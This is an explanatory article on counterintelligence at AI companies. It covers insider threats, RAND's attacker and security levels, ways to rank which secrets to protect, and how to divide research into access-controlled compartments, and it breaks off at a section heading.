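# Counterintelligence programmes for AI companies: compartments, monitoring and deception against espionage

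## What counterintelligence means in an AI company

Counterintelligence is the work of finding, blocking, exposing or misleading people who collect secrets for a foreign state or a competitor. For most of its history it was government work. The FBI, which leads it inside the United States, has done it since 1917. Companies that build advanced AI models, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), have taken it up only in the past few years. Rivals and foreign governments want the files that make up a trained model, the research methods behind it, and the company's plans, all of which a thief can copy without anything going missing. The AI companies' suppliers of chips, computing and software often hold some of the same secrets or have a way to reach them.

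Executive Order 12333, the main order governing American intelligence agencies, defines counterintelligence as gathering information and acting to "identify, deceive, exploit, disrupt, or protect against espionage" and related threats such as sabotage. *Artificial Intelligence* (Baker, 2018) was an early application of that definition to AI developers. Jim Baker, a former general counsel of the FBI, describes the field as reactive because its purpose is to stop harm, but also as proactive because its officers look for an adversary's people and plans before anything has visibly gone wrong. A company can copy much of this approach but not the powers that go with it. The FBI can tap phones, search homes in secret and recruit sources inside a foreign service. A company controls its buildings, its computers and the terms on which it employs people, and must go to the authorities for most other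 things.

### How it differs from cybersecurity

People in ordinary cybersecurity spend most of their effort keeping intruders out by patching software, checking passwords and looking for connections that should not exist. Counterintelligence staff assume that the adversary is a patient person who may already have a badge and a valid login. This person opens only files that he or she has permission to open, so no break-in alarm goes off.

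*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation RAND, builds this assumption into its definition of theft. Under that definition, transferring a secret is theft if the company did not authorise the transfer, whatever credentials the attacker holds. An employee who is allowed to read a design document but passes it to a competitor therefore counts as an attacker.

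Baker points out that a spy wants the victim never to learn of the theft or, failing that, never to learn who did it. A criminal gang that locks up a company's files, by contrast, announces itself because it wants to be paid. A company that has found no spies therefore has little evidence that there are none. Spies also try to fool investigators, and Baker warns that investigators can miss a real operation or spend months on the wrong person or on a plot that does not exist.

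Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 methods of attack in nine categories. One category, human intelligence, includes bribery, extortion, seduction, planted job candidates, former staff and coaxing secrets out of people in conversation. The 20 specialists they consulted, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten remotely, consistently named it as the top concern. This finding rests on expert judgement rather than a count of thefts, which would be hard to make reliably because successful thefts go unnoticed. The same specialists thought that some mundane routes, such as exposed passwords and badly configured systems, were open even to amateurs, so counterintelligence must supplement ordinary security rather than replace it.

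Counterintelligence has three functions: denying access, detecting collection and deceiving the collector. A company denies access by reducing the number of people who can reach a secret, for instance by opening a project only to named staff. It detects collection by noticing signs that somebody is gathering material, which may come from logs, a colleague's report or an unusual run of downloads. It deceives by planting something false. The company may give each reader a slightly different copy of a document, so that a leaked copy can be traced to its source, or leave a decoy file that nobody has an honest reason to open. In the most ambitious deceptions, it may feed a rival false research results.

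Each function makes the others easier. If two thousand people may open a file, an investigator learns almost nothing from seeing that one of them did, but if only twelve may, a single unusual visit stands out. A spy hired as a researcher will do ordinary research all day, so a decoy may be the only way to distinguish the spy from other researchers.

### Kinds of insider

An insider is anyone with authorised access, such as an employee, a contractor or a supplier's engineer who services the machines. Most insiders are loyal. Those who do damage come to do it in different ways, and a measure that works in one case can be useless in another.

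The careless insider means no harm, but he might tell a friend at another laboratory what his team tried last month, or reveal too much on a conference slide. The specialists in the RAND study treated this kind of talk as a major risk that technical controls alone cannot address. A skilled collector can encourage it by steering a friendly conversation towards the subject, which intelligence officers call elicitation. The disgruntled insider acts deliberately but alone, out of a grievance or to impress a new employer. Former employees, whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list as a separate risk, still remember what they learned after the company closes their accounts.

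A recruited insider has agreed to work for someone else, for money, conviction, affection or the promise of a better job. Recruiters seldom begin by asking for secrets. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative quoted in Ma (2026), *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*, says the approach may begin at a conference, through a business introduction, over drinks or on a dating app. Two cases made the subject front-page news in autumn 2026. US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, and Jensen Huang lost his post as head of the chip maker Nvidia after admitting an affair with a woman whom US officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence.

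Coercion replaces the inducement with a threat, such as blackmail or pressure on relatives within a foreign government's reach. A coerced employee may have passed every check honestly when joining. Constantin (2026) notes in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that Anthropic warned, in a filing to US regulators before its shares began trading in November 2026, that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure staff after they join.

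The planted insider is hostile before the first day of work. Anthropic's filing also states that "individuals seeking employment under false identities" have targeted the company and that it expects more of them. The report of past targeting is stronger evidence than the warning about the future, because companies list every risk they can think of in such filings. Generative AI has made the method easier. According to TechRadar, software can now write the applications, produce the documents and supply answers live during a remote interview, so a handful of people can run many false candidates. Planted staff also defeat behaviour analytics, a standard tool for catching insiders. This software learns each user's normal activity and flags departures from it, so if someone spies from the first day, it learns the spying as normal.

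### Weights and insights

Model weights, the very large file of numbers produced by training an AI model, are one of the two assets that matter most. Anyone who copies the file can run the model, adapt it and make money from it without repeating the research or paying for the training. Having the weights in a single large file also helps the defender, because the company can keep it on a few servers, let very few people near them and watch for large outgoing transfers.

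Algorithmic insights are the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. Some concern training, such as a new model design or a better way of cleaning data. Others apply afterwards, when engineers refine a trained model or make it run faster. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the value of stealing one with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of improving a model by training it on people's judgements of its answers. A spy who had obtained the method before publication would have had no model to run, but could have used it to improve every language model trained from then on. They also report that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, roughly a threefold gain each year. A thief still needs computing power, data and capable engineers to use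 a stolen method, but one who lacks them can sell it to someone who has them.

Insights are much harder to protect than weights. They exist in code, chat messages, design documents and the memories of the people who worked on them, and even important ones can be small. The transformer, the design underlying today's language models, is based on an idea so compact that participants in a RAND workshop could imagine a similar one leaking through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. A hidden microphone or a glance at someone's screen may be all a spy needs to steal an insight, whereas a microphone can at most help with a longer operation to steal weights. A thief who has the weights can also work out some of the techniques used to make them.

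AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report that draws on five people familiar with OpenAI's practices, describes how the company handled both assets. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single shared repository, and anyone with access could see the technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. Much of the research documentation was on Slack, a workplace chat service, and GitHub, a site for storing code. OpenAI replied that it has restricted access to sensitive work and holds much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. It also said that the shared repository contains neither the weights nor other critical details of its models. Both accounts can be true, because a company can guard its weights closely while leaving many of its insights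 open to staff. Former employees took some comfort in the repository being so dense that an outsider might get lost in it, but AI agents can now read through that much material.

### How strong an attacker to plan for

A company can't defend everything against everyone, so it needs a way to specify which attackers it plans to defend against. RAND's scale of operational capacity, introduced in its 2024 report on protecting model weights, sorts attacks by the people, time and money behind a single operation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues apply the same scale to insights.

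| Level | Typical attacker | People | Time | Budget for one operation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OC1 | Amateur | 1 | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional hacker taking an opportunity | 1 | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicate or industrial spies; also any insider acting alone | 10 | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| OC4 | Leading state agency, standard operation | 100 | A year | Up to $10 million |
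| OC5 | Leading state agency, top-priority operation | 1,000 | Years | Up to $1 billion |

These are rough definitions, not measurements of real operations. The top two levels differ from the rest in more than money, because states also have legal cover, the ability to intercept communications and, at OC5, access built up over decades. RAND estimates that the most capable countries can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. They reserve OC5 for the handful of operations they care about most.

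Insiders are hard to place on the scale. RAND puts them in OC3 because defending against a senior researcher who turns against the company costs about as much as defending against a ten-person criminal team, even though the measures only partly overlap. That seems right for a disgruntled employee acting alone. But an employee recruited by a foreign intelligence service is backed by the training, equipment and patience of OC4 or OC5, so a company that prepares for insiders at OC3 is prepared only for those acting alone.

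Each attacker level has a matching insight security level (ISL1 to ISL5) and weight security level (WSL1 to WSL5). The protections range from routine good practice to isolated facilities that few companies could build without government help. A system at the fourth level should stop most OC4 operations. For the fifth level, RAND says only that a company could "plausibly" claim to stop most of what OC5 attackers try. A company could choose different levels for the two assets, such as WSL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its insights, if it thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights.

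### Who does the work

The best public figures on staffing come from Revelio Labs, a firm that tracks workforce data. Reuters compiled them for a report of 12 November 2026, and Ma repeated them in *Fortune* two days later. Anthropic hired 9 people for counterintelligence work in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026 up to that point. OpenAI hired 9 in 2025 and 22 in 2026, and Nvidia hired 16 in 2026. Most of the salaries are between $200,000 and $500,000. At those rates, Anthropic's 33 recruits cost between $6.6 million and $16.5 million a year in pay, about the budget of one OC4 operation.

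Job advertisements show what AI companies expect of their security staff. *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网, reports that in early 2024 OpenAI was advertising for an insider-risk investigator with at least three years' experience, at $140,000 to $275,000. In 2026 it advertised for a senior global security investigator with eight years' experience and a US government security clearance, at $230,400 to $500,000 before shares and bonus. The senior investigator is to look for threats before they cause an incident, using logs, access records, public sources and interviews, and to vet hardware, software and suppliers. The job also involves working with the personnel, legal and IT departments, and sometimes with the police. Anthropic splits the work between a threat-intelligence engineer, who tracks the hacking groups that target AI laboratories, and internal-risk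 staff, who conduct sensitive interviews with employees.

Many of the senior people come from government. OpenAI put Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency (NSA), on its board in 2024. In August 2025 it made Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, its global head of corporate security. Constantin, summarising a *Financial Times* investigation, writes that OpenAI has also hired from the CIA. Anthropic set up a national security advisory council in 2025 whose members include David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA, and Dave Luber, a former head of cybersecurity at the NSA. It has also recruited from the intelligence agencies for its internal-risk roles. Board members and advisers do not run investigations, so their appointments are better evidence of a company's contacts and intentions than of its ability to catch spies.

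Growth has not been steady either. In 2025 OpenAI laid off some members of its insider-risk team, which worked to keep material such as model weights from leaving the company. Zafar's *OpenAI Fires Members Of Team Responsible For Preventing Software Theft* reports this, citing *The Information*. OpenAI confirmed the change and said it was adjusting to the wider range of threats that a growing company faces. That may well be true, since Mahairas arrived in the same year. But Revelio's figures count the people who join and leave out those who depart, so outsiders cannot tell from them how large the team is.

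Non-specialists also do some of this work. The Reuters report in AsiaOne describes years of complaints from OpenAI staff, some of whom concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. OpenAI says it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. In August 2026, according to one of Reuters's sources, Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive overseeing product development, moved a quarter of the company's production engineers onto security infrastructure. That is probably more people than the year's 22 counterintelligence hires. The move came two months before the arrest over the recording device.

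## Deciding which secrets to protect, and against whom

A company can't protect every file as heavily as its model weights, so a counterintelligence programme begins by deciding which secrets matter most. The company lists them and records where each one is and how many people have access to it. For each one, it then estimates what a thief would gain and how long the advantage would last, identifies the most likely thieves, and chooses a level of protection.

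### Listing the secrets

Model weights will be near the top of any AI company's list of secrets to protect, but most AI companies also have models they don't sell. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, recommends an inventory of the models a company uses only internally, because some are more dangerous than its public ones. These include models without the usual safeguards, which staff use for testing, and models that researchers have trained to misbehave so they can study the behaviour. The essay suggests adding training data and proprietary algorithms. Business plans also belong on the list, as do records of failed experiments, which a rival could use to avoid repeating them.

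A single method can exist in code, documents and people's memories at once, so the list should give every location, including slides and chat channels. It should also note whether outsiders can work the secret out from the product, for example from how fast a model answers, because such a secret won't last long after launch.

The count of people with access should cover contractors, suppliers' engineers and automated accounts as well as employees, so it can be far larger than the payroll. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that roughly 50,000 people had access to Anthropic's models through platforms for collecting human feedback, and that outside vendors, not Anthropic, vetted them. Chatting with a model is very different from being able to copy its weights, so the count should record what each group can do. Brass-Gershovich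 and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with broad access to the codebase may reveal restricted material to someone who has no permission to see it. If it can, the count for that material should include everyone who uses the assistant.

How long a secret stays valuable depends on how soon something better replaces it and how soon somebody else discovers it independently. Some innovations give an advantage for only weeks, others for years. The RAND study does not estimate the damage from any particular theft, so each company has to make its own estimates, and they will be rough.

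### A worked example

Suppose a laboratory called Larkfield spends $300 million on each major training run and has four secrets to assess. The laboratory and all its figures are invented.

| Secret | Location | People with access | Gain to a thief | Useful life | Likeliest thief | Level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights of its best model | One group of servers | 14 | $300 million | 9 months | Foreign state | WSL4 |
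| Training method that cuts the cost of a run by a third | Code, documents, chat, memories | 210 | $300 million | 18 months | Foreign state helping its own laboratories | ISL4 |
| Faster way to run a finished model | Code; partly visible from outside | 400 | $600,000 | 3 months | Opportunistic hacker | ISL2 |
| Plan for buying chips | Email, board slides | 25 | $20 million | 6 weeks | Competitor | ISL3 |

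A thief who takes the weights avoids paying for one training run. The training method saves $100 million on each run, so a rival that trains as often as Larkfield would save $300 million over three runs in 18 months.

Larkfield can compare these gains with the budgets on RAND's scale of attackers. A standard operation by a leading state agency (OC4) costs up to $10 million, and stealing either the weights or the method would bring in thirty times that. A top-priority state operation (OC5) can cost up to $1 billion, more than either theft would return in money alone. Larkfield therefore plans to stop OC4 operations. The faster way to run a model is worth less than the $1 million that a criminal syndicate (OC3) might spend, so ISL2 is enough to protect it.

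The chip plan shows why Larkfield has to identify who would steal a secret as well as what they would gain. The plan is worth $20 million, which would cover the cost of an OC4 operation, but a competitor is most likely to want it, and a competitor can hire industrial spies but can't tap a telephone network. Larkfield therefore chooses ISL3. RAND designed its levels for weights and insights, not chip plans, so Larkfield borrows the measures that fit.

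This comparison has weak points. A state may want a model for military reasons unrelated to saving on training. An insider acting alone spends almost nothing, so a disgruntled engineer could profit from the $600,000 secret even though a hired team could not. A thief's gain can also differ widely from the victim's loss. The gain helps predict who will attack, but Larkfield should set its security budget by what it would lose, including any harm that others could do with a stolen model.

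Larkfield probably can't reach ISL4 soon. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think AI companies can start on ISL3 today, but they warn that parts of ISL4, such as shielded rooms and new procedures for checking staff, take a long time to prepare. A cheaper first step is to check how many of the 210 people who can read about the training method work on it. If only 60 do, Larkfield can remove access for the other 150 with little disruption. It should also put an expiry date on each entry, because some secrets, such as the plan to buy chips, don't need guarding once they are public.

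### What stolen research is worth

The estimates of gain are the least certain numbers in the table. The best historical evidence on them comes from East Germany, where the Stasi's foreign intelligence service recorded what its informants sent home. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, Albrecht Glitz and Erik Meyersson (2020) compared those records for 1970 to 1989 with the gap between the same industries in West and East Germany in total factor productivity, the output an industry gets from a given amount of labour and capital.

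The gap narrowed more in industries that received more stolen information. Glitz and Meyersson estimate that without the spying, the average gap at the end of the Cold War would have been 6.3 percentage points larger. Most of the benefit came from relatively few high-quality pieces of information. Industries already close to the West German standard gained most.

The study covers whole industries, so it doesn't show what any single firm gained. The stolen secrets also weren't randomly assigned. Spies may have concentrated on industries that the government already favoured in other ways, although the result held when Glitz and Meyersson accounted for several other channels through which technology could have arrived. Espionage helped East Germany but didn't substitute for a working economy, and the country stayed well behind the West. Still, ranking secrets makes sense if most of the value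 lies in a few items, and theft is more worrying when the rival is capable.

A modern example, the Chinese developer DeepSeek, suggests why a rival short of chips would want better methods. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models were competitive with leading American ones on several tests despite using about a tenth of the computing power. They credit this partly to algorithmic innovation and do not present it as a case of theft. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing for V3's final training run, which excludes the earlier research and experiments. A company estimating the value of its own methods should include those earlier costs, because a thief would avoid them too.

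### How large the threat is

In July 2026 former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). On 2 December *The New York Times* published an investigation based on court records and more than 20 interviews. *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (IANS, 2026) summarises its findings: foreign spies are targeting the leading AI companies more often and more aggressively, and the threat comes from Russia, Persian Gulf states and corporate competitors as well as China. A member of Google's security team estimated that suspected honey traps, in which a spy uses romance or sex to gain access, had nearly doubled in a year.

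Court records prove much less. The Disruptive Technology Strike Force, which the US government set up in early 2023 to fight technology theft, had brought 25 criminal cases by the end of 2024. In January 2026 a jury convicted the former Google engineer Linwei Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets, which an FBI official called the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. A judge or an appeals court can still overturn a jury's verdict. The OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recorder is charged with intercepting conversations, not with working for a foreign government, and has pleaded not guilty. *The Cold War has come to Silicon Valley* (Durns, 2026) describes a case with an explicit link to a state, in which a Russian is accused of following employees of the defence technology company Palantir on Moscow's behalf. Those charges date from November 2026, and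 no court has tested them yet.

Neither convictions nor warnings give a reliable count. Convictions understate the problem because prosecutors need proof that they can show in open court, and a company may prefer to dismiss a suspect quietly. Warnings can overstate it. Constantin quotes the head of Strider as saying that big technology companies are targeted "in the same way" as countries, but Strider sells help against such threats. Reports of honey traps will also rise when a company starts telling its staff to look out for them, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all did in 2026.

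The closest thing to a regular count comes from the US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which collects reports from defence contractors and universities that hold security clearances. In fiscal 2025 it identified roughly 2,900 incidents of foreign entities seeking sensitive information or technology, up about 7% from more than 2,700 in its previous report. Over the same period, the suspicious contacts these organisations reported fell from about 32,000 to just over 22,000. The figures cover far more than AI, and they depend on what people choose to report and how the agency classifies it.

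There is enough evidence to conclude that several states and some competitors are trying to steal AI secrets, but not enough to say how often they succeed. A company should therefore base its protection of each secret on the secret's value and how easily someone could reach it. It should be wary of any budget based on a claimed growth rate in spying.

### Which routes thieves are likely to take

RAND's 2026 study is the most systematic attempt to rank the ways of stealing AI insights. It covers 44 methods of attack, of which 38 come from RAND's earlier work on model weights and six are new ones that matter more for ideas than for weights. The new methods include coaxing secrets out of people, learning them from former employees, and "shoulder surfing" (reading someone's screen in passing).

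Two weeks before the two-day workshop in May 2025, the researchers sent the 20 specialists worksheets. For each method, the specialists judged, yes or no, whether attackers at each level could carry it out and whether defences could reduce the risk. The researchers combined these judgements into scores from 1 to 5, then compared the attackers' scores with the defenders' to find where a proposed security level looked too weak or too strong. They also interviewed eight specialists for 45 minutes each.

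Human intelligence was the top concern, but even amateurs could do more than use exposed passwords and badly configured systems. They could also trick staff into giving access, exploit former employees, or tamper with the free software components that AI developers rely on. Tampering with hardware was much harder for weak attackers because it takes physical access or a relationship with a manufacturer. A company should close the routes open to amateurs first, however its table rates the threat from foreign states, because those routes work mainly through the defender's own mistakes and stronger attackers can use them too.

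The panel had only 20 members, and their backgrounds affected their answers. Four were security engineers, four were security leaders and three specialised in human intelligence attacks. Only one worked in AI research and one in AI safety, so the panel had little first-hand knowledge of how researchers share ideas at work. Some participants from traditional cybersecurity questioned whether soundproofing and shielded rooms were worth the cost, while most of those from the intelligence world thought them essential against states. A different panel might have defined the fourth or fifth security level differently. The concern about insiders is more reliable, because the specialists overwhelmingly agreed on it.

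The ratings may also be out of date. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), which covers misuse of its models from December 2025 to August 2026, describes attackers using AI to work faster and on more targets "with fewer resources". If ten people can now do what took a hundred in 2025, a defence built to stop ten people is weaker than its RAND rating. A company should test the 2025 ratings against current AI tools before relying on them.

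### Which attackers the companies plan for

AI companies' published safety frameworks give some idea of which attackers the companies expect to stop. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a voluntary framework for preventing catastrophes, included a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Its security measures aimed to stop attackers other than states from stealing model weights. Until 14 May 2025, the only insiders this target excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". On that date Anthropic narrowed the target to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state.

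Anthropic explained the change in terms of catastrophic risk. Its main worry at this level was that models could help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons. That danger grows when many people get a model without safeguards, and Anthropic thought a widely shared trick for defeating the safeguards was more likely to cause this than theft. The few employees able to steal the weights would therefore add little to the risk. This is a reasonable argument about weapons, but it does not address commercial loss, such as a company losing its lead when a rival recruits a senior researcher.

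The names of the levels can also mislead, because RAND's third security level is supposed to stop insiders, while ASL-3 does not cover sophisticated ones. *Closing the AI Security Gap* judges that security at the leading AI companies is broadly equivalent to RAND's third level and so would not stop a state. That comparison may overstate how well the companies are protected against insiders.

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. The industry recommendations go much further. Developers should have security roughly at RAND's fourth level once AI can replace the scarce experts needed to design new biological weapons, or can automate AI research. In the case of automated research, they should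 also be able to withstand malicious insiders with the highest access, including the chief executive. Anthropic does not commit to meeting these recommendations on its own, though it would delay development to meet them if it had a clear lead over its competitors.

Anthropic's plan for the age of automated research includes two measures aimed at stronger attackers. The company intends to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for threats, including suspicious behaviour by insiders. It also plans ambitious research into stopping the world's best-resourced attackers, and work on two such projects had begun by April 2026, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*. These steps are useful, but by announcing them Anthropic is not claiming that it can withstand a state today.

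Anthropic's behaviour suggests that it expects stronger attackers than ASL-3 covers. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that Anthropic concluded in early April that its exposure was growing faster than its defences, and describes its Mythos model as "capable enough to be a target for well-resourced attackers". The company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems containing weights or customer data.

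OpenAI's equivalent, the Preparedness Framework, requires additional safeguards for models that reach or are about to reach its "Critical" level of capability, even if OpenAI never releases them. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, which quotes the rule, finds that the details of those safeguards are vague or missing. Suppliers and customers can't tell from the rule whether OpenAI plans to stop OC3 or OC4 attackers.

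A company therefore shouldn't use a safety framework as its counterintelligence plan, because the framework covers harm to the world from dangerous models and may leave out a training method or a business plan. The assessment should name the attackers it excludes, so that the people who approve it know which losses they are accepting.

### Two common mistakes

The first mistake is to protect everything equally. If the common level of protection is high, work slows down. RAND expects security to become a noticeable constraint at ISL3 and to reshape the whole organisation at ISL4. Nearly every document ends up with the top label, managers grant exceptions every week, and staff move their discussions to private phones to get their work done. If the common level is low, nobody complains, but an ordinary engineer can read about projects unrelated to their job. Former staff described this problem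 with OpenAI's shared code repository. In either case, departments will disagree about which five secrets matter most.

The second mistake is to protect only the weights. Companies are tempted to do this because the weights are one valuable file, and success in protecting them is easy to report. Several known incidents did not involve weights. *Closing the AI Security Gap* cites a 2023 incident in which a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology. In April 2026, on the day Anthropic launched Mythos Preview for selected organisations, an unauthorised group reached the model through a contractor's access and could use it without having to copy it.

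A company might protect the servers holding its model weights with strict access rules and detailed logs, but leave the method used to train the model in an open chat channel. If a competitor then starts using the same unpublished technique, the security team can report that no weights have left the company, but can't explain how the competitor got the technique. The competitor may have developed it independently. To investigate, the team would need a list of everyone who could read about the method and a record of who did. If it has neither, the company has left the method out of its counterintelligence programme.

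## Dividing research into compartments

A compartment is a defined body of information open only to named people. Larkfield, the invented laboratory, would create a simple one by opening its training method only to the 60 people who work on it. Compartments limit how many people and machines hold each idea. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat them as the main way to protect algorithmic insights, and the specialists they consulted strongly agreed.

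### What a short access list is worth

A rough calculation gives an idea of the benefit. Suppose each person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a spy, independently of everyone else. The chance that any one person is honest is then 0.999. The chance that all n people with access to a secret are honest is 0.999 multiplied by itself n times, so the chance that at least one is a spy is:

P = 1 − 0.999^n

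| People with access | Chance of at least one spy |
| --- | --- |
| 60 | 6% |
| 210 | 19% |
| 300 | 26% |
| 3,000 | 95% |

Nobody knows the true rate, and 1 in 1,000 is only a convenient figure. The shorter list would still be much safer at 1 in 10,000, where the chance would be 26% for 3,000 people and 0.6% for 60.

Compartments limit what each spy can see without reducing the number of spies a company employs. A company that divides 3,000 staff into 50 compartments of 60 still has a 95% chance of employing at least one spy, and employs three on average, but each spy sees one compartment instead of all 50.

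The formula overstates the gain from a short list because it assumes independence, whereas spies choose their targets. A foreign service that wants Larkfield's training method will try to recruit from the 60 people who know it, so each of them is more likely to be a spy than the average employee. If the risk for each is 1 in 100, the chance of a spy among the 60 is 45% rather than 6%. The short list still helps, because Larkfield can vet and support 60 people much more carefully than 3,000.

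Spies may also come in groups, for instance when one recruiter works through a circle of friends or plants several job candidates. If they always came in threes, the chance of at least one spy among 3,000 people would fall to 63%. But any group that got in would be more dangerous, because its members could cover for one another and approve one another's requests.

Giving people access to several compartments undoes much of the gain. If each of the 3,000 employees joins five of the 50 compartments, the average access list grows from 60 people to 300, and the chance that it includes a spy rises from 6% to 26%. System administrators are a greater danger. Forty administrators who can open all 50 compartments have 2,000 permissions between them, as many as 2,000 researchers with one compartment each. There is a 4% chance that one of the forty is a spy, who could take everything. Larkfield should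 therefore count the compartments each person can enter as well as the people in each compartment.

### Setting up and running a compartment

A boundary disrupts work least where few people need to cross it. A company can look for such places by checking who edits the same code and attends the same meetings. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest several possible divisions, such as separating research prototypes from production systems, or general techniques from those specific to dangerous capabilities. They leave the choice to each company, but advise tighter boundaries around techniques that work on many kinds of model or will stay valuable for a long time.

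A company can sometimes split a single method between compartments. If Larkfield's method combines a new way of mixing data with a new training schedule, perhaps 35 people need only the data part, 20 need only the schedule, and five need both. A spy among the 35 would then learn only the data part. But if the two groups have to consult each other every hour, the company will have to grant so many exceptions that the split protects very little.

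Each compartment needs an owner to decide who gets access and what information can be shared outside it. The owner should be a senior member of the research team, because a security officer may not realise that one number in a summary reveals the method. A deputy should handle requests when the owner is on holiday. Someone senior to the owner should hear appeals, because otherwise the owner could use secrecy to keep rival teams out.

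The access list should name each person, the reason for their access and the date their access ends. It should include administrators as well as researchers. Staff often keep their old permissions when they change jobs, so someone has to compare the list regularly with what the computers and door locks allow.

A codeword lets people refer to a compartment without describing it. A thief would know to look in a folder called "cheaper training" but not in one called ALPINE. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend using the codeword in access systems, work tickets and non-disclosure agreements, and keeping the list that matches codewords to projects secret. Codewords give only light protection, because colleagues soon work out what a team does from the people on it, and a thief may guess that the projects with the strictest locks are the most valuable.

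People outside a compartment will need some of the information in it. A sanitised summary that answers their question but leaves out the method is often enough. The person asking explains what decision the answer is for, someone inside the compartment writes the summary, and the compartment's owner checks it and records who received it. Summaries that are harmless individually can reveal a method when combined, so the owner should reread the earlier ones before approving another.

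The owner should review the whole compartment at fixed intervals, perhaps every three months, to remove people who no longer need access and check whether the secret is still worth keeping. If the method has appeared in a competitor's paper, the owner should close the compartment. Companies that never close compartments will end up with hundreds, and staff will stop taking them seriously.

### From informal rules to separate buildings

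Under RAND's insight security levels (ISLs), compartments get stricter as the expected attacker gets stronger. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with one request at an imaginary company, FrontierOrg. Its training team has a recipe for reaching a given level of performance with much less computing power than competitors need. Dr. Chen, on the team that chooses training data, needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the mix of data.

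If FrontierOrg has no security programme, Dr. Chen asks a colleague for the training recipe on Slack. The colleague pastes it into a channel that dozens of people can read, and she downloads it to her laptop. Anyone who breaks into one of those accounts gets a method worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and FrontierOrg can't find out how many copies exist. At ISL1, the company encrypts its messages and logs who sends them, but it has no compartments. Dr. Chen opens the training team's files and reads the full recipe, as any other employee could.

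Compartments begin at **ISL2** as an informal rule that teams share sensitive research only with people who need it. For example, Dr. Chen can't open the training team's files, so she asks her manager, who asks the head of that team. She receives a summary of how efficiency varies with the data, which is all she needs. A hacker who took over her account would get the summary and her own team's files, but not the training recipe. This rule takes few resources but depends entirely on people's judgement, so a friendly spy may still talk a colleague into sending the full document.

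At **ISL3** the company writes down its compartments and its computers enforce them. The recipe belongs to ALPINE and Dr. Chen's work to SUMMIT. Staff sign a non-disclosure agreement for each compartment they join and learn its rules. An identity system checks who each user is and what they may open. It applies the access lists to every connected service, so when an owner removes a name, that person loses access to the code, documents and chat at the same time. The system can also consider the user's project, location and device. Administrators get special rights only for a particular task and a short time, which reduces the danger from people who can open everything.

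Files at this level carry labels that stop users from saving them in the wrong place. An ALPINE researcher writes the summary for Dr. Chen and sends it through a logged channel. Monitoring software raises an alert because nothing has passed from ALPINE to SUMMIT before. A spy who tried to collect material from many compartments by asking for it would leave a record of the requests.

**ISL4** is meant to protect a compartment even when an attacker controls a neighbouring compartment's machines. Each compartment has its own encryption keys and, where possible, its own key management system. An intruder who fully controlled every SUMMIT server would find nothing there that unlocks ALPINE's files. The operating system also tracks files, so if Dr. Chen copies part of the ALPINE summary into a report, the report inherits the summary's restrictions. Her computer will then block her from putting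 the report on a removable drive or an unapproved server unless someone grants a logged exemption.

Two authorised ALPINE staff must now approve her request, and her copy carries a unique mark. Outside assessors test each compartment for forgotten ways in, such as a shared database. None of this stops an authorised ALPINE researcher from reading the recipe and remembering it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues claim only that a planted employee would be limited to one area of research, and say such people remain hard to detect.

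At **ISL5** the two teams work in separate shielded buildings, use separate suppliers and have no network between them. Nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments at a time, and anyone who moves between them must first spend time away from both. Dr. Chen doesn't know who works in ALPINE. Her request goes through administrators who may not see technical content. Two ALPINE researchers write the summary, a security officer reviews it, and two people carry it on a removable drive to an agreed handover point. With these measures in place, a foreign service needs a separate operation against each compartment.

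The story is an illustration, not a test, and its question is convenient because Dr. Chen knows exactly what to ask and a summary is enough to answer it. She receives much the same answer at ISL2 as at ISL5, but getting it takes two conversations at ISL2 and a small logistics operation at ISL5. At no level does the scenario account for researchers who never request a useful result because they don't know it exists.

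### Tents and closed buildings

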